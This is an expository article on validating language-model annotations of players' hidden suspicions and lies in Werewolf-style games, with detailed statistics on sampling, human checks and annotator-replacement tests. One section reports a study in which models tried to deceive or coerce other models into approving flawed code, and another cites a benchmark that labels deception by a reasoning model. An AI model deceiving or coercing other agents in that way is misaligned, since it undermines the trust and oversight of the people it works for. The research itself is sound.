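For their MIDA dataset, Kang and colleagues combined the full record with an account of what each player knew. The games use the rules of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has a single night and a single day. Some roles swap cards during the night, so a player's role can change without the player knowing. Gemini-2.5-Pro therefore had to reconstruct the night step by step before going through the transcript line by line to work out what each speaker knew at the time.

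If K is everything that speaker s knows at time t and φ is the content of the statement, the label is:

- **True** if K implies φ
- **False** if K implies that φ is false
- **Neutral** otherwise

Suppose the Seer, who may look at another player's card, sees that C is a villager, and another player then swaps C's card. Under the rulebook, the Seer's statement "I looked at C's card and it was the villager" is still true. An annotator that worked from the final roles might mark it false, which would be hindsight leakage. A werewolf who claims to be the Robber is also lying under the rulebook, even if the claim happens to match some other fact about the game that the werewolf doesn't know. A lucky guess is labelled neutral because the speaker had no basis for it.

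Hindsight is less likely to distort these labels than labels of suspicion, because the rules determine what each player saw. The model still received the vote results, which no speaker had during the discussion and which the labelling rules don't require. Removing them would have been a simple precaution.

The rulebook is precise because it labels opinions as neutral. "I feel like Laura is suspicious" is neutral, whoever says it. So is a wolf's remark that a fellow wolf probably isn't one, even though the speaker knows better. If the wolf says outright, "He isn't a werewolf," the label is false. The wolf's two statements are equally dishonest, but only the second makes a claim that can be refuted from the log. MIDA's labels therefore record whether a factual claim fits the speaker's knowledge, not whom the speaker suspects.

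If the checked fifth of the novice games contained about 164 of the 819 utterances, 96.6% agreement means that reviewers changed only five or six labels. Yet on the corrected labels, the macro-F1 of one evaluated model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dropped from 56.1 to 51.0, while its accuracy stayed at 76.9%. Most statements are neutral, so a few changes among the rare true and false ones can change macro-F1 considerably. The error rate for true and false statements may also be higher than the overall 3.4%.

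### Labelling voiced suspicion

The Werewolf belief-shift study by Yang and colleagues uses labels that sound closer to hidden states. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled a message "suspect" if the speaker raised the possibility that another player was on the wolf team, and "accuse" if the speaker said so outright.

Both labels describe what people do by speaking. "Suspect" here means that the speaker hedged, so a wolf who says a villager "might be a wolf" gets the label despite knowing that this is false. Claude's 96% agreement with the two authors who relabelled a sample is therefore evidence that a model can recognise accusations, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise beliefs.

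Yang and colleagues measured beliefs separately, on a scale from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf), and showed each evaluated model only what a particular villager could have observed. The answers suggest that the distinction between hedged suspicion and direct accusation matters to listeners. When a villager spoke, a hedged suspicion moved belief about its target towards "wolf" by an average of 0.49 points, and a direct accusation by 0.98. When a wolf spoke, the average shifts were 0.30 and 0.74.

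The evaluated models saw their earlier rating when they reported the shift in belief, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored them. Similarly, an annotator model that sees its own label for turn 11 when it labels turn 12 will be more consistent, but it may also carry an early mistake through the rest of the game.

### Giving the model examples and asking for evidence

Putting some of the human annotations in the model's instructions as worked examples can improve the labels directly. The best examples are moments that the definitions leave in doubt, such as a polite question to a player who turns out to be a wolf, a bluff between allies, or a vote without comment. Each example should show only what the participant knew, because the model is more likely to use the players' roles if the examples include them.

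*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tests a related arrangement, in which people code most of a set of comments and a model codes the rest with access to the human annotations. The title indicates that the models did poorly. The researchers argue that it would make no sense in such a project to withhold the consensus people have already reached. They also note that their test favours the model, since a real replacement would have to flag the difficult comments on which people disagreed. A Werewolf team can address this by including disputed moments among its examples and marking them as disputed.

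For each label, the model should cite the turns it relied on. Otherwise a reviewer who sees the label "suspects" has to guess what it was based on. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes this problem with annotations of evaluative language, which were hard to assess because the researchers didn't know what the annotators had focused on. The Avalon prompt mentioned above avoids the problem by having the model split a message into claims and match each one to a detail of the game. In one example, a player, Kira, says that the last round failed with Jane on the team. The model marks this claim as contradicted because the team was Paul and Sam, but it does not mark Kira's opinion of Paul.

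Citations also allow an automatic check for leakage. A program can reject any label that cites a turn after the moment in question or an event that A did not witness. In the worked example, it would reject the label based on A's vote the next day. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* applies the same test to every claim in a model's reasoning. But the check covers only what the model wrote down. A model that has seen B's role can be influenced by it and still cite only turn 12, so citations can't replace a cut record.

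### Setting aside human annotations

A team that has reports from 30 games might take prompt examples from five, revise its instructions on ten, and set aside 15 until the instructions are final. It should split the data by game rather than by turn. If A's report from turn 11 is in the prompt and the one from turn 12 is in the test, the model can score well by copying the earlier one. If the team changes a definition because of an error in the 15 games it set aside, those games no longer give an independent result.

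*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) follows this division for a simpler task, judging whether a model's answer to a problem is correct. GPT-4o mini labelled the training and validation data, and master's students labelled a test set by hand. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the students' on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of answers in three datasets. The researchers still advise caution about using its labels for evaluation. The students had reference answers, but none exists for A's suspicion, so a Werewolf team shouldn't expect the same rates.

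The people who provide the held-out annotations must not see the model's labels first, because suggested labels can strongly influence their choices. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that when crowd workers saw labels suggested by GPT, the F1 score of their labels against GPT's rose by 0.32 on average. With suggestions from Llama, agreement with Llama's labels rose by 0.35. In one condition, the rarest label in its group became nearly five times as common. Annotations made this way would overstate the annotator model's accuracy.

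### What a missing annotation means

Human annotations are often incomplete, and how to interpret the gaps depends on why they exist. If the team questioned players in 30 randomly chosen games out of 200, the players' hidden states in the other 170 are simply unknown. If players could press a button whenever they became suspicious, the gaps are harder to interpret. People tend to mark what strikes them, so a missing mark may mean that A trusted B, that A's suspicion was mild or old, or that A was busy typing. In Song and colleagues' dataset, annotators deliberately highlighted only decisive moments by the best players, so a missing highlight does not mean that the player had no view at that moment.

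Suppose that A suspects someone at 200 of 1,000 moments but marks only the 60 at which the suspicion is strongest. A team that treats every unmarked moment as "does not suspect" will put the rate of suspicion at 6% when it is really 20%. It will also prefer the wrong annotator model:

| Annotator model | Moments labelled "suspects" | Share of those with a mark | Agreement with the marks | Kappa |
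|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 200 real suspicions | 200 | 30% | 86% | 0.41 |
| Finds only the 60 strongest | 60 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The first model labels everything correctly, but 140 of its labels are counted as false alarms. The second model gets a perfect score even though it misses 70% of real suspicions.

The simplest way to avoid mistaking a missing annotation for a "no" is to record "no" as a separate answer. The Diplomacy data has separate codes for a lie, a truthful message and a missing annotation. If the team has only marks of suspicion, it can measure how many of them the model finds, but it can't count false alarms until somebody has asked about a random sample of unmarked moments. For the same reason, unmarked moments shouldn't be used as examples of "does not suspect" in the instructions.

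Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for data of this kind. It treats the marked items as positive and the rest as an unknown mixture of positives and negatives. Suppose that a classifier flags 54 of the 60 marked moments, or 90%, and 206 of the 940 unmarked ones. Taken at face value, its false-alarm rate is 206/940, or 22%. But 140 of the unmarked moments involve real suspicion. If the classifier also finds 90% of those, they account for 126 of the 206 flags. That leaves 80 false alarms among 800 real negatives, or 10%. In general:

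false-alarm rate = (u − h × s) / (1 − h)

Here u is the share of unmarked moments that the classifier flags, h is the share of unmarked moments that are really positive, and s is the share of positives that the classifier finds. During training, the method makes the same subtraction from the penalty for flagging unmarked moments, so the classifier doesn't learn that every unmarked moment is a "no".

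The correction assumes that the team knows h, which can't be determined from the marks alone. It also assumes that the marked positives resemble the unmarked ones, which is doubtful when people mark what stands out to them. If the classifier finds only half of the 140 milder suspicions, they account for just 70 of its flags. The other 136 are false alarms, and the true rate is 17%.

Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *PU-Lie*, used the method to detect lies in the Diplomacy messages. They represented each message with BERT, an older language model, and added features such as hedging, pronouns, sentiment and the state of the game. They left BERT's parameters unchanged, so only 1,345 parameters needed training. They set the share of lies at 5% and treated messages without a lie label as a mixture of lies and truthful messages. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.60, compared with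 0.55 for the best of six alternatives and 0.51 for a model trained on extra copies of the lies.

The result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Senders in this dataset marked truthful messages as well as lies, so many of the "unlabelled" messages probably had a usable negative label. Kuwar and colleagues don't report how many lacked one. Their classifier also differs from the alternatives in its architecture, and it is the only one for which they describe tuning the threshold for calling a message a lie, so no comparison isolates the effect of positive-unlabelled learning. They acknowledge that the fixed 5% is a limitation. It would be a serious one in Werewolf, where suspicion becomes more common as a game goes on.

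### Completing participants' own reports

The most direct use of partial annotations would be to give a model the full log and some of A's own reports, and have it fill in the rest. To test its accuracy, the team could withhold some reports and count how many the model recovers. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no study that had done this for suspicions or beliefs, and so no published accuracy figure.

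Some studies come close. Stepputtis and colleagues have the necessary reports from their Avalon players. Their models carry a list from round to round that marks each player as good, evil, Merlin or unknown, but the list contains the models' own guesses, and the task is to identify the players' true roles. In *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment* (2024), a model reads an interview transcript and answers a psychiatric questionnaire as if it were the person interviewed. This is a form of completing self-reports, but the answers concern the person's general condition rather than a belief that may change with the next message. The Map Task study by Chen and colleagues had models predict a participant's next report from earlier ones, but didn't show them the turn that the report described.

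A team could run the missing study with the Avalon data. It would hide a random selection of each player's reports in the test games, show the model the remaining earlier reports and the player's view of the game, and compare its answers with the hidden reports. The team would also need a simple baseline that copies the player's last visible report. If A's view of B changes at only one report in ten, copying the previous report is right 90% of the time without using the log. The team should therefore also score the model on just the reports where A's view changed, because copying always fails there.

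## Collecting human judgements to check the labels

An annotator model may produce hundreds of thousands of labels when the team can only afford to have people check a few hundred. How good the labels look can depend heavily on which labels the team picks to check and on whether the people see the model's answer before giving their own.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest approach is to pick moments at random. The agreement rate in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole dataset. But if players suspect each other at only 5% of moments, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten cases of suspicion, too few to tell how often the model misses them.

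Teams can get more cases of the less common label by sampling separately from each of the model's labels. Suppose the annotator model labels 200 moments "suspects" and 1,800 "does not". People then read 100 randomly chosen moments from each group.

| Model's label | All moments | Moments read | Suspicion found by readers | Estimated cases among all moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
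| Does not suspect | 1,800 | 100 | 4 | 72 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 84 | 232 |

Taken raw, the sample suggests that the model finds 80 of 84 cases, or 95%. But each moment read from the "suspects" group represents two moments in the dataset, while each one from the other group represents 18. The four missed cases therefore stand for about 72. After reweighting, the model finds 160 of 232 cases, or 69%. In general:

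sensitivity = (Y × c) / (Y × c + N × m)

Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" labels in the whole dataset, c is the share of sampled "yes" labels that readers confirm, and m is the share of sampled "no" labels where they find a missed case. Other measures, such as agreement, also need reweighting. Agreement in this sample is 88% before reweighting and 94% after, because the model does best on the large group that the sample underrepresents.

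Most of the uncertainty comes from the four missed cases. If readers find 4 in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%, which means 28 to 177 missed cases in the dataset. Even if the 160 were exact, sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% to 85%. If people instead read 400 of the "does not" moments and found 16 missed cases, the range for sensitivity would narrow to between 58% and 78%. Extra reading therefore helps most with the "does not" labels.

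Other models can also help to choose the sample. Random selection is unbiased, but a small random sample can give an estimate that is far off. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws 20 random candidate samples and calculates how closely the judge model's scores agree with those of several other models in each. It picks the sample whose agreement is closest to that of the whole dataset, and people label only that sample. Compared with ordinary random selection, this reduced the average error in estimates of the judge's agreement with people by 18.7%.

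Unell and colleagues tested the method on graded scores for texts such as stories and summaries. It works only if samples that are typical of how models agree with each other are also typical of how they agree with people, which nobody has shown for hidden states. The method is also designed to produce a good single estimate, without guaranteeing a valid margin of error. A Werewolf team that wants to publish a margin of error is better off selecting samples at random within each group.

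### How precise a check is

For a share p measured on n randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 96% agreement on 150 items, as in the Werewolf belief-shift study, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04/150), or about 3 percentage points.

That margin applies only to overall agreement. If the state occurs in 5% of items, a random sample of 150 contains only about seven or eight cases. A model that finds six out of seven has a measured sensitivity of 86%, but the true figure could be from about 49% to 97%. Measuring a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten points requires about 61 real cases, and finding that many would take about 1,230 randomly chosen items.

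The formula also assumes the items are independent, but moments from the same game aren't, because a model that misreads one player early on may repeat the mistake for the rest of the game. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of moments taken from each game and ρ measures how alike the results are within a game, with 0 meaning no more alike than results from different games. With ten moments from each of 15 games and a ρ of 0.1, the 150 items are equivalent to only about 79 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 4.3 points. A team could avoid the wider margin by taking one moment from each of 150 games, but readers would have to follow 150 games instead of 15.

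### Blind answers and shown labels

In a blind check, people answer the question themselves without seeing the model's label. The alternative is to show them the label and ask whether it is correct. This is quicker to set up and suits findings that consist of a quotation and a category, but it changes what the check can measure.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, used both designs in one study. They had language models try to influence other models through persuasion, deception or coercion, for example to get flawed code approved. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the transcripts. To validate its scores, the researchers hired 247 people through Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants. They rated 300 transcripts, chosen to cover different settings, kinds of influence and lengths. Fifty-three of the transcripts got a second rating from another person,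 making 353 ratings in total.

In the first part, annotators saw only the conversation and answered up to four yes/no questions, such as whether the first model had expressed a threat. They were asked to answer from their own reading. In the second part, they saw each passage that Claude had flagged, with its label, and said whether the label seemed correct.

| What annotators judged | Agreement with Claude | Agreement between two annotators |
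|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, blind | 75% (kappa 0.45) | 68% (kappa 0.27) |
| Persuasion findings, shown | 76% | 75% (kappa 0.19) |
| Coercion findings, shown | 83% | 77% (kappa 0.29) |
| False-claim findings, shown | 85% | 77% (kappa 0.01) |
| Self-report findings, shown | 89% | 81% (kappa −0.04) |

Raters completed the yes/no part blind, before they saw Claude's findings. However, 247 people produced 353 ratings, so some must have rated a second transcript after seeing Claude's findings on the first, which slightly weakens the blinding.

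The 75% and the 76% to 89% measure different things. In the blind part, annotators could answer "yes" where Claude had said "no", so the 75% reflects both Claude's misses and its false alarms. In the second part, they saw only what Claude had flagged and could reject findings but not report ones it had missed, so those figures estimate the share of its findings that are right. This part has no kappa against Claude because Claude had, in effect, said "yes" to every item. The questions also differed, so we can't use the gap between 75% and 89% to measure how much the labels swayed people.

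The low kappas between annotators are a reason for caution when annotators are shown the labels they are checking. Two people judging the same false-claim findings agreed 77% of the time, but since both usually answered "correct", they would have agreed about as often by chance. Knowing that one person had rejected a finding was almost no help in predicting whether the other would. The crowd's 85% therefore gives little idea of which findings were wrong. In a separate audit of 104 transcripts, Smith and colleagues found that 23% of Claude's false-claim flags were wrong, and they corrected several common kinds of error throughout the dataset.

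Disagreements can come from unclear instructions as well as from the model's mistakes. The researchers read 48 disagreements, giving priority to findings that both annotators had rejected. They judged 12 to be real errors by Claude, such as flagging a refusal when the first model had only declined a request from the other side. Almost all of the remaining 36 came from ambiguous instructions. For example, Claude counted offers to change a proposal wherever they came in the conversation, while annotators didn't count those made after the proposal had been rejected. A Werewolf team might find a similar split over a player who votes for B only to break a tie. More labelling wouldn't settle that, because the team has to decide what it means by "suspects".

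### What suggestions do to human labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, describes a preregistered experiment that measured how much seeing a label sways people. The published version lists 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, while a preprint lists 410 annotators. In the main part, crowd workers labelled 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, using a list of 20 themes. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

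One group of crowd workers worked without help, and their choices covered 40% of GPT-4's labels. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as "suggested tags", as suggested tags "from AI", or already highlighted on the form. Their choices covered 81% to 87% of the labels, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Coverage was higher than in the unaided group even when people were told that the tags came from an AI.

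When Schroeder and colleagues scored each model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for GPT-4 and from 0.44 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1. Only the reference labels had changed. For one theme, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

A team running such a check would see few signs of trouble. When GPT-4's suggestions were already highlighted, the share of its labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%, which the team could easily mistake for better human agreement. Annotators who saw suggestions generally reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, although they did no better on the test questions. They also took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 for unassisted annotators, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful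 the suggestions were.

The assisted labels in the experiment weren't necessarily worse. Unassisted annotators often disagreed, and a suggestion may have reminded some people of a theme they had overlooked. The annotators were also crowd workers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might be harder to sway. But a human check is meant to provide evidence independent of the model, and it no longer does so once the model's answer has influenced the human's. This influence is also likely to be strong for hidden states, since a reader who is unsure whether A suspects B has little basis for rejecting a confident suggestion.

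After people have given blind answers, a team can show them the model's labels and ask them to explain any disagreement, which helps to find unclear definitions. The team should calculate its agreement figures from the blind answers.

### Who should judge and what they should see

Unless the reference is A's own report, the choice of judge is usually between experts, crowd workers and the researchers themselves.

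Experts can label consistently. For *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) needed reliable labels to test lie detection, but the benchmark they started from had only a judge model's labels. They had two specialists in language-model deception independently label 600 responses by DeepSeek-R1, along with the reasoning the model wrote before each response. Kappa was 0.84 for the responses and 0.87 for the reasoning, and the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion. In the study by Smith and colleagues, kappa was only 0.27 on the blind questions. Expertise may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks were different. The specialists could compare each response with a scenario that supplied the relevant facts, which is easier than judging a villager's private suspicion.

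The drawback is cost. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Experienced Werewolf players would charge much less, but few may be available. Smith and colleagues paid £3 to £8 per transcript, plus bonuses to bring everyone up to the UK living wage. Before bonuses and platform fees, their 353 ratings would have cost about £1,100 to £2,800.

Researchers often do the labelling themselves because they know the definitions and work for free. Their labels are a fair test of whether the model follows the instructions as intended, but a poor test of whether the instructions are clear, because the researchers wrote them and already know how to resolve the ambiguities. Outsiders exposed the confusion over changed proposals, which the people who wrote those instructions might never have noticed. Researchers may also hope for a good result, which is another reason to hide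 the model's labels from them.

Human judges should normally see the same material as the annotator model, including the definitions and worked examples. Otherwise, a disagreement may only mean that one side had more information. Smith and colleagues let annotators open the source documents when judging false claims, which made sense because people often can't tell from a conversation alone that a claim is false. They also found that Claude tended to follow its worked examples, which were somewhat broader than the definitions, while people who saw both tended to follow the definitions.

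In Werewolf, the model and the readers should both see only the part of the record that A could see, since if they all know the roles, they can agree because of the same hindsight. The team should also shuffle the "suspects" and "does not" moments together and not tell readers how many there are of each, because a reader who knows that a moment comes from the "does not" pile has in effect seen the label. At least two people should label some of the same items before discussing them, since a consensus reached in discussion doesn't show how much they initially disagreed.

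### When crowd workers use language models

Crowd workers may ask a chatbot for the answer, in which case the check compares one model with another. Suppose workers who answer honestly agree with the annotator model on 75% of items, and the rest copy the annotator model's label. If 8% of answers are copied, measured agreement is 0.92 × 75% + 8% = 77%. If 84% are copied, it is 96%. Workers who use a different model will agree with the annotator model less often, but the result is still weaker evidence about human judgement than it appears.

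In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin asked about 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same questions about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model for at least one written answer. The samples were small and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions, but a gap that large is a good reason to choose the platform carefully.

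The best evidence on AI use by Prolific participants comes from direct observation. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with 712,930 of their Prolific submissions. Participants had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of the submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35%, and most came from single studies that relied on self-reports or unreliable detection tools.

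The 1% is reassuring, but it may underestimate chatbot use among people checking Werewolf labels. It leaves out other chatbots, which 76.5% of the donors used more than once a month. It is also an average over many kinds of study, and chatbot use was more common in longer studies. People might give a long game log to a chatbot instead of reading it themselves. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise a text.

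A team can't count on the usual safeguards either. About half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended ones. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions were known to forbid AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing some written by language models. The signs they mentioned most often were very fast completion and an AI-like writing style, which can't show in a "yes" or "no" answer.

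One easy precaution is to ask participants not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants, none came under suspicion, although such a small group can't rule out occasional use. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. Limiting how many items each person can label should also help, since 5% of the workers in the Prolific study produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

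In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a test for fixed answers that doesn't require inspecting any text. They first get a language model's labels for the same items. Then, among items with the same model label, they compare how often two workers agree on the same item with how often their answers match across different items.

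Suppose that the model says "does not" at 100 moments. Two honest readers each see suspicion at ten of them, six of which are the same, so they agree on 92 of the 100. If we instead compared one reader's answer at one moment with the other's answer at a different moment, they would match only 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. The ten-point difference means that the readers are responding to something in the game that the model's label doesn't capture. Two workers who copied the model would match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference would be zero.

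Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats. It was good at catching workers who copied a model or answered at random for some of their items. It can fail when workers blend their own judgement with a model's, or when they use a model whose errors differ from those of the team's model. Honest workers will also score near zero if they have to guess the answers, so a low score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating.

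### What a report of a human check must state

A reader can judge a human check only if the report gives these details:

- How the team chose the items, how many it took from each game and each label, and how it reweighted the results.
- Who the judges were, how the team recruited them, and whether they had helped to write the instructions or knew the expected result.
- What the judges saw, including any roles, later turns, definitions or worked examples.
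- Whether they answered before seeing the model's label. If they only reviewed labels, the result should be called an acceptance rate, not agreement.
- The full table of human and model answers, with "cannot tell" as a separate category, so that readers can work out sensitivity, specificity and kappa for themselves.
- The number of real cases in the sample and a margin of error for each main figure, allowing for several moments from the same game.
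- How often the judges agreed with each other before any discussion, and how the team settled their disagreements.
- What the team did to prevent or detect the use of language models, and how many answers it removed.
- Whether the team changed its instructions or corrected any labels after seeing the results, and whether the published figures come from before or after.

For the 2,000-moment example, it would be informative to report that two outside readers labelled 100 "suspects" and 100 "does not" moments without seeing the model's labels, and that after reweighting, the model found an estimated 69% of the suspicion they saw, with a plausible range of roughly 47% to 85%. "Our labels showed 88% agreement with human readers" would be true of the sample but much less informative.

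## Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

A blind human check shows how often the annotator model agrees with people, but not whether that is often enough for it to replace them. No fixed accuracy or kappa can determine this, because people also disagree with each other, and more on some tasks than on others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six models with human annotators on ten datasets. In one, crowd workers had sorted the relation between two words into one of 16 types. Two people agreed on 33% of items. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38%, yet passed a test of whether it could replace one of the workers. On comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the question set by Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed on 66% of items, and GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% but failed the test.

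A model's score therefore means little until the team knows what one more human would have scored.

### The human ceiling

In the blind part of the check by Smith and colleagues, two annotators gave the same answer 68% of the time. Two readers who each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree equally often (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Suppose three such readers label some moments from a Werewolf game and the team treats the majority answer as correct.

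| Annotator | Expected match with the majority |
|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 90% |
| One of the three readers | 84% |
| A fourth reader of the same skill | 74% |

The majority is wrong at about 10% of moments, so even a perfect annotator can't score above about 90%. A model that scores 75% looks poor but does as well as a fourth reader. Omar, Dror and colleagues point out in *ALTRA-TEST* (2026) that this ceiling depends on the task, and that nobody can judge a score without knowing it.

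The three readers outscore the fourth only because each one's own vote helps decide the majority. To compare a person fairly with a model, the team has to leave that person's labels out of the reference.

### The alternative annotator test

The test by Calderon and colleagues does this for each annotator in turn. It needs at least three people who have labelled a random sample of the same material.

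1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. For graded ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
2. Count the items on which the model is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the items on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
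3. Test whether the model's share of items is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and count the annotators the model beats. The model passes if it beats at least half.

For the third step, each item gets a value d, which is −1 if the model is closer, +1 if the person is closer and 0 for a tie. With s as the standard deviation of d and n as the number of items, the test statistic is:

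t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose three readers label 100 Werewolf moments and the team leaves out the first reader. The model is at least as close to the other two as the first reader is on 85 moments, and the first reader is at least as close as the model on 80. Ties count toward both totals, which add up to 165, so 65 moments are ties. The model is closer on 20 moments and the first reader on 15. The mean of d is −0.05 and s is 0.59, which gives a standard error of 0.059.

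| Margin | t | One-sided p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.05 − 0.1) / 0.059 ≈ −2.5 | 0.0065 | The model wins |
| 0 | −0.05 / 0.059 ≈ −0.8 | 0.20 | The model does not win |

Without a margin, a lead of five moments in 100 could easily be luck. The same lead would become significant at roughly 400 moments.

The correction is needed because each extra test gives the model another chance to win by luck, and because the tests overlap, with each reader forming part of the reference for the others. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for this. With three readers and a 5% error rate, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The last p-value within its limit counts as a win, as do all smaller ones. If the p-values are 0.0065, 0.015 and 0.20, the model beats two of the three readers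 and passes. If the second is instead 0.03, which would be significant without the correction, the model beats only one reader and fails.

Each annotator should label at least 30 items, since the t-test is unreliable below that. In the experiments, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1. On three of the datasets, no number of items was enough with a margin of 0.1.

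To compare models with each other, Calderon and colleagues average the first share, 85% in the example, over all the annotators and call the result the average advantage probability. It is easy to misread, because 65 of those 85 points are ties. Ties are very common with yes/no labels and three readers, because the model and the person left out always tie when the two remaining readers disagree with each other.

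At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, with some choice of prompt. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. Results also varied within datasets. In describing skin lesions in photographs, all the models passed on colour but struggled with shape. In rating emotional support for queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity but all failed on four of the other nine criteria. The criteria that models found difficult often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, as labelling suspicion does. A Werewolf team should therefore test "A voices suspicion of B" and "A believes that B is a wolf" separately.

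A model can pass the basic test without finding any cases of a rare state. Suppose all three readers see suspicion at the same 4 of 100 moments, and each also sees it at 2 moments where the others don't. Compared with the reader left out, a model that always answers "does not" is closer to the other two readers at 2 moments and less close at 4. The mean of d is 0.02, and with a margin of 0.1, t is about −3.3. The same holds whichever reader is left out, so the model beats all three.

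Calderon and colleagues found something similar in their experiments. On one criterion for rating summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Only Mistral-7B, a small model, gave it about as often, and it did far better on that criterion than stronger models. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. If the 4 moments of agreed suspicion counted as much as the other 96 together, the model that always answers "does not" would lose.

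### What justifies a margin

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The margin is largest for experts because they cost the most to employ, and smallest for crowd workers because unreliable annotators call for a stricter comparison. The choice of margin can decide the result, since nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with a margin below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3.

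How far a model can trail the reader and still win depends on the number of items as well as the margin. In the example with 100 moments, a margin of 0.1 is about the size of the sampling error, so a model has to be roughly level with the reader to win. Raising the margin to 0.2 lets it trail by about ten points. With 1,000 moments and a similar pattern of ties, a model could win at a margin of 0.1 while trailing by nearly seven points.

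The cost argument is reasonable when a team needs many labels and could afford only a few human ones, but it is weaker when the labels will serve as ground truth, because accuracy then matters more than price. The recommended margins are also most lenient when the humans are experts, whose labels are probably the most accurate. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin the researcher can reasonably defend, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one ground for choosing it. An evaluation should give that ground priority. If the team wants to detect differences of three points between evaluated models, it can't readily accept labels that are ten points worse than a human's.

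The team should choose the margin before it sees the results. It should also report how many readers the model beats at smaller margins, so that others can see how much the model's passing result depends on the chosen margin.

### When different people label different items

Following a Werewolf game takes time, so a team might recruit 60 people, assign three to each of 20 games, and have them label five moments per game. That gives 100 moments with three labels each, but each person has labelled only five. The team can't use the alternative annotator test because it needs more items from each person.

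Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for such cases. Instead of comparing the model with particular people, it compares the agreement within an all-human panel to the agreement after the model replaces one member. It needs at least three human labels per item but not the identities of the people who gave them. In each of several hundred rounds, a program:

1. draws a random sample of items, as large as the original set, in which an item may appear more than once;
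2. draws k human labels for each item, normally three;
3. replaces one of the k labels, chosen at random, with the model's;
4. calculates the agreement of the all-human panel, R_h, and of the mixed panel, R_m, normally with Krippendorff's alpha.

The model passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds. Here the margin is not fixed but depends on how much the humans disagree:

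ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement the team will accept. Its default is 0.1, which Omar and colleagues set using panels of three, so k_c is 3. The ratio k_c / k reduces the margin for larger panels, where one replaced label has less effect. If three readers have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. With panels of six, the margin would be 0.02.

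Because alpha corrects for chance, AltRA-Test detects the model that always answers "does not". In the example where suspicion is rare, the three readers have an alpha of about 0.65. When the model replaces one of them, alpha falls to about 0.31, a drop almost ten times the margin.

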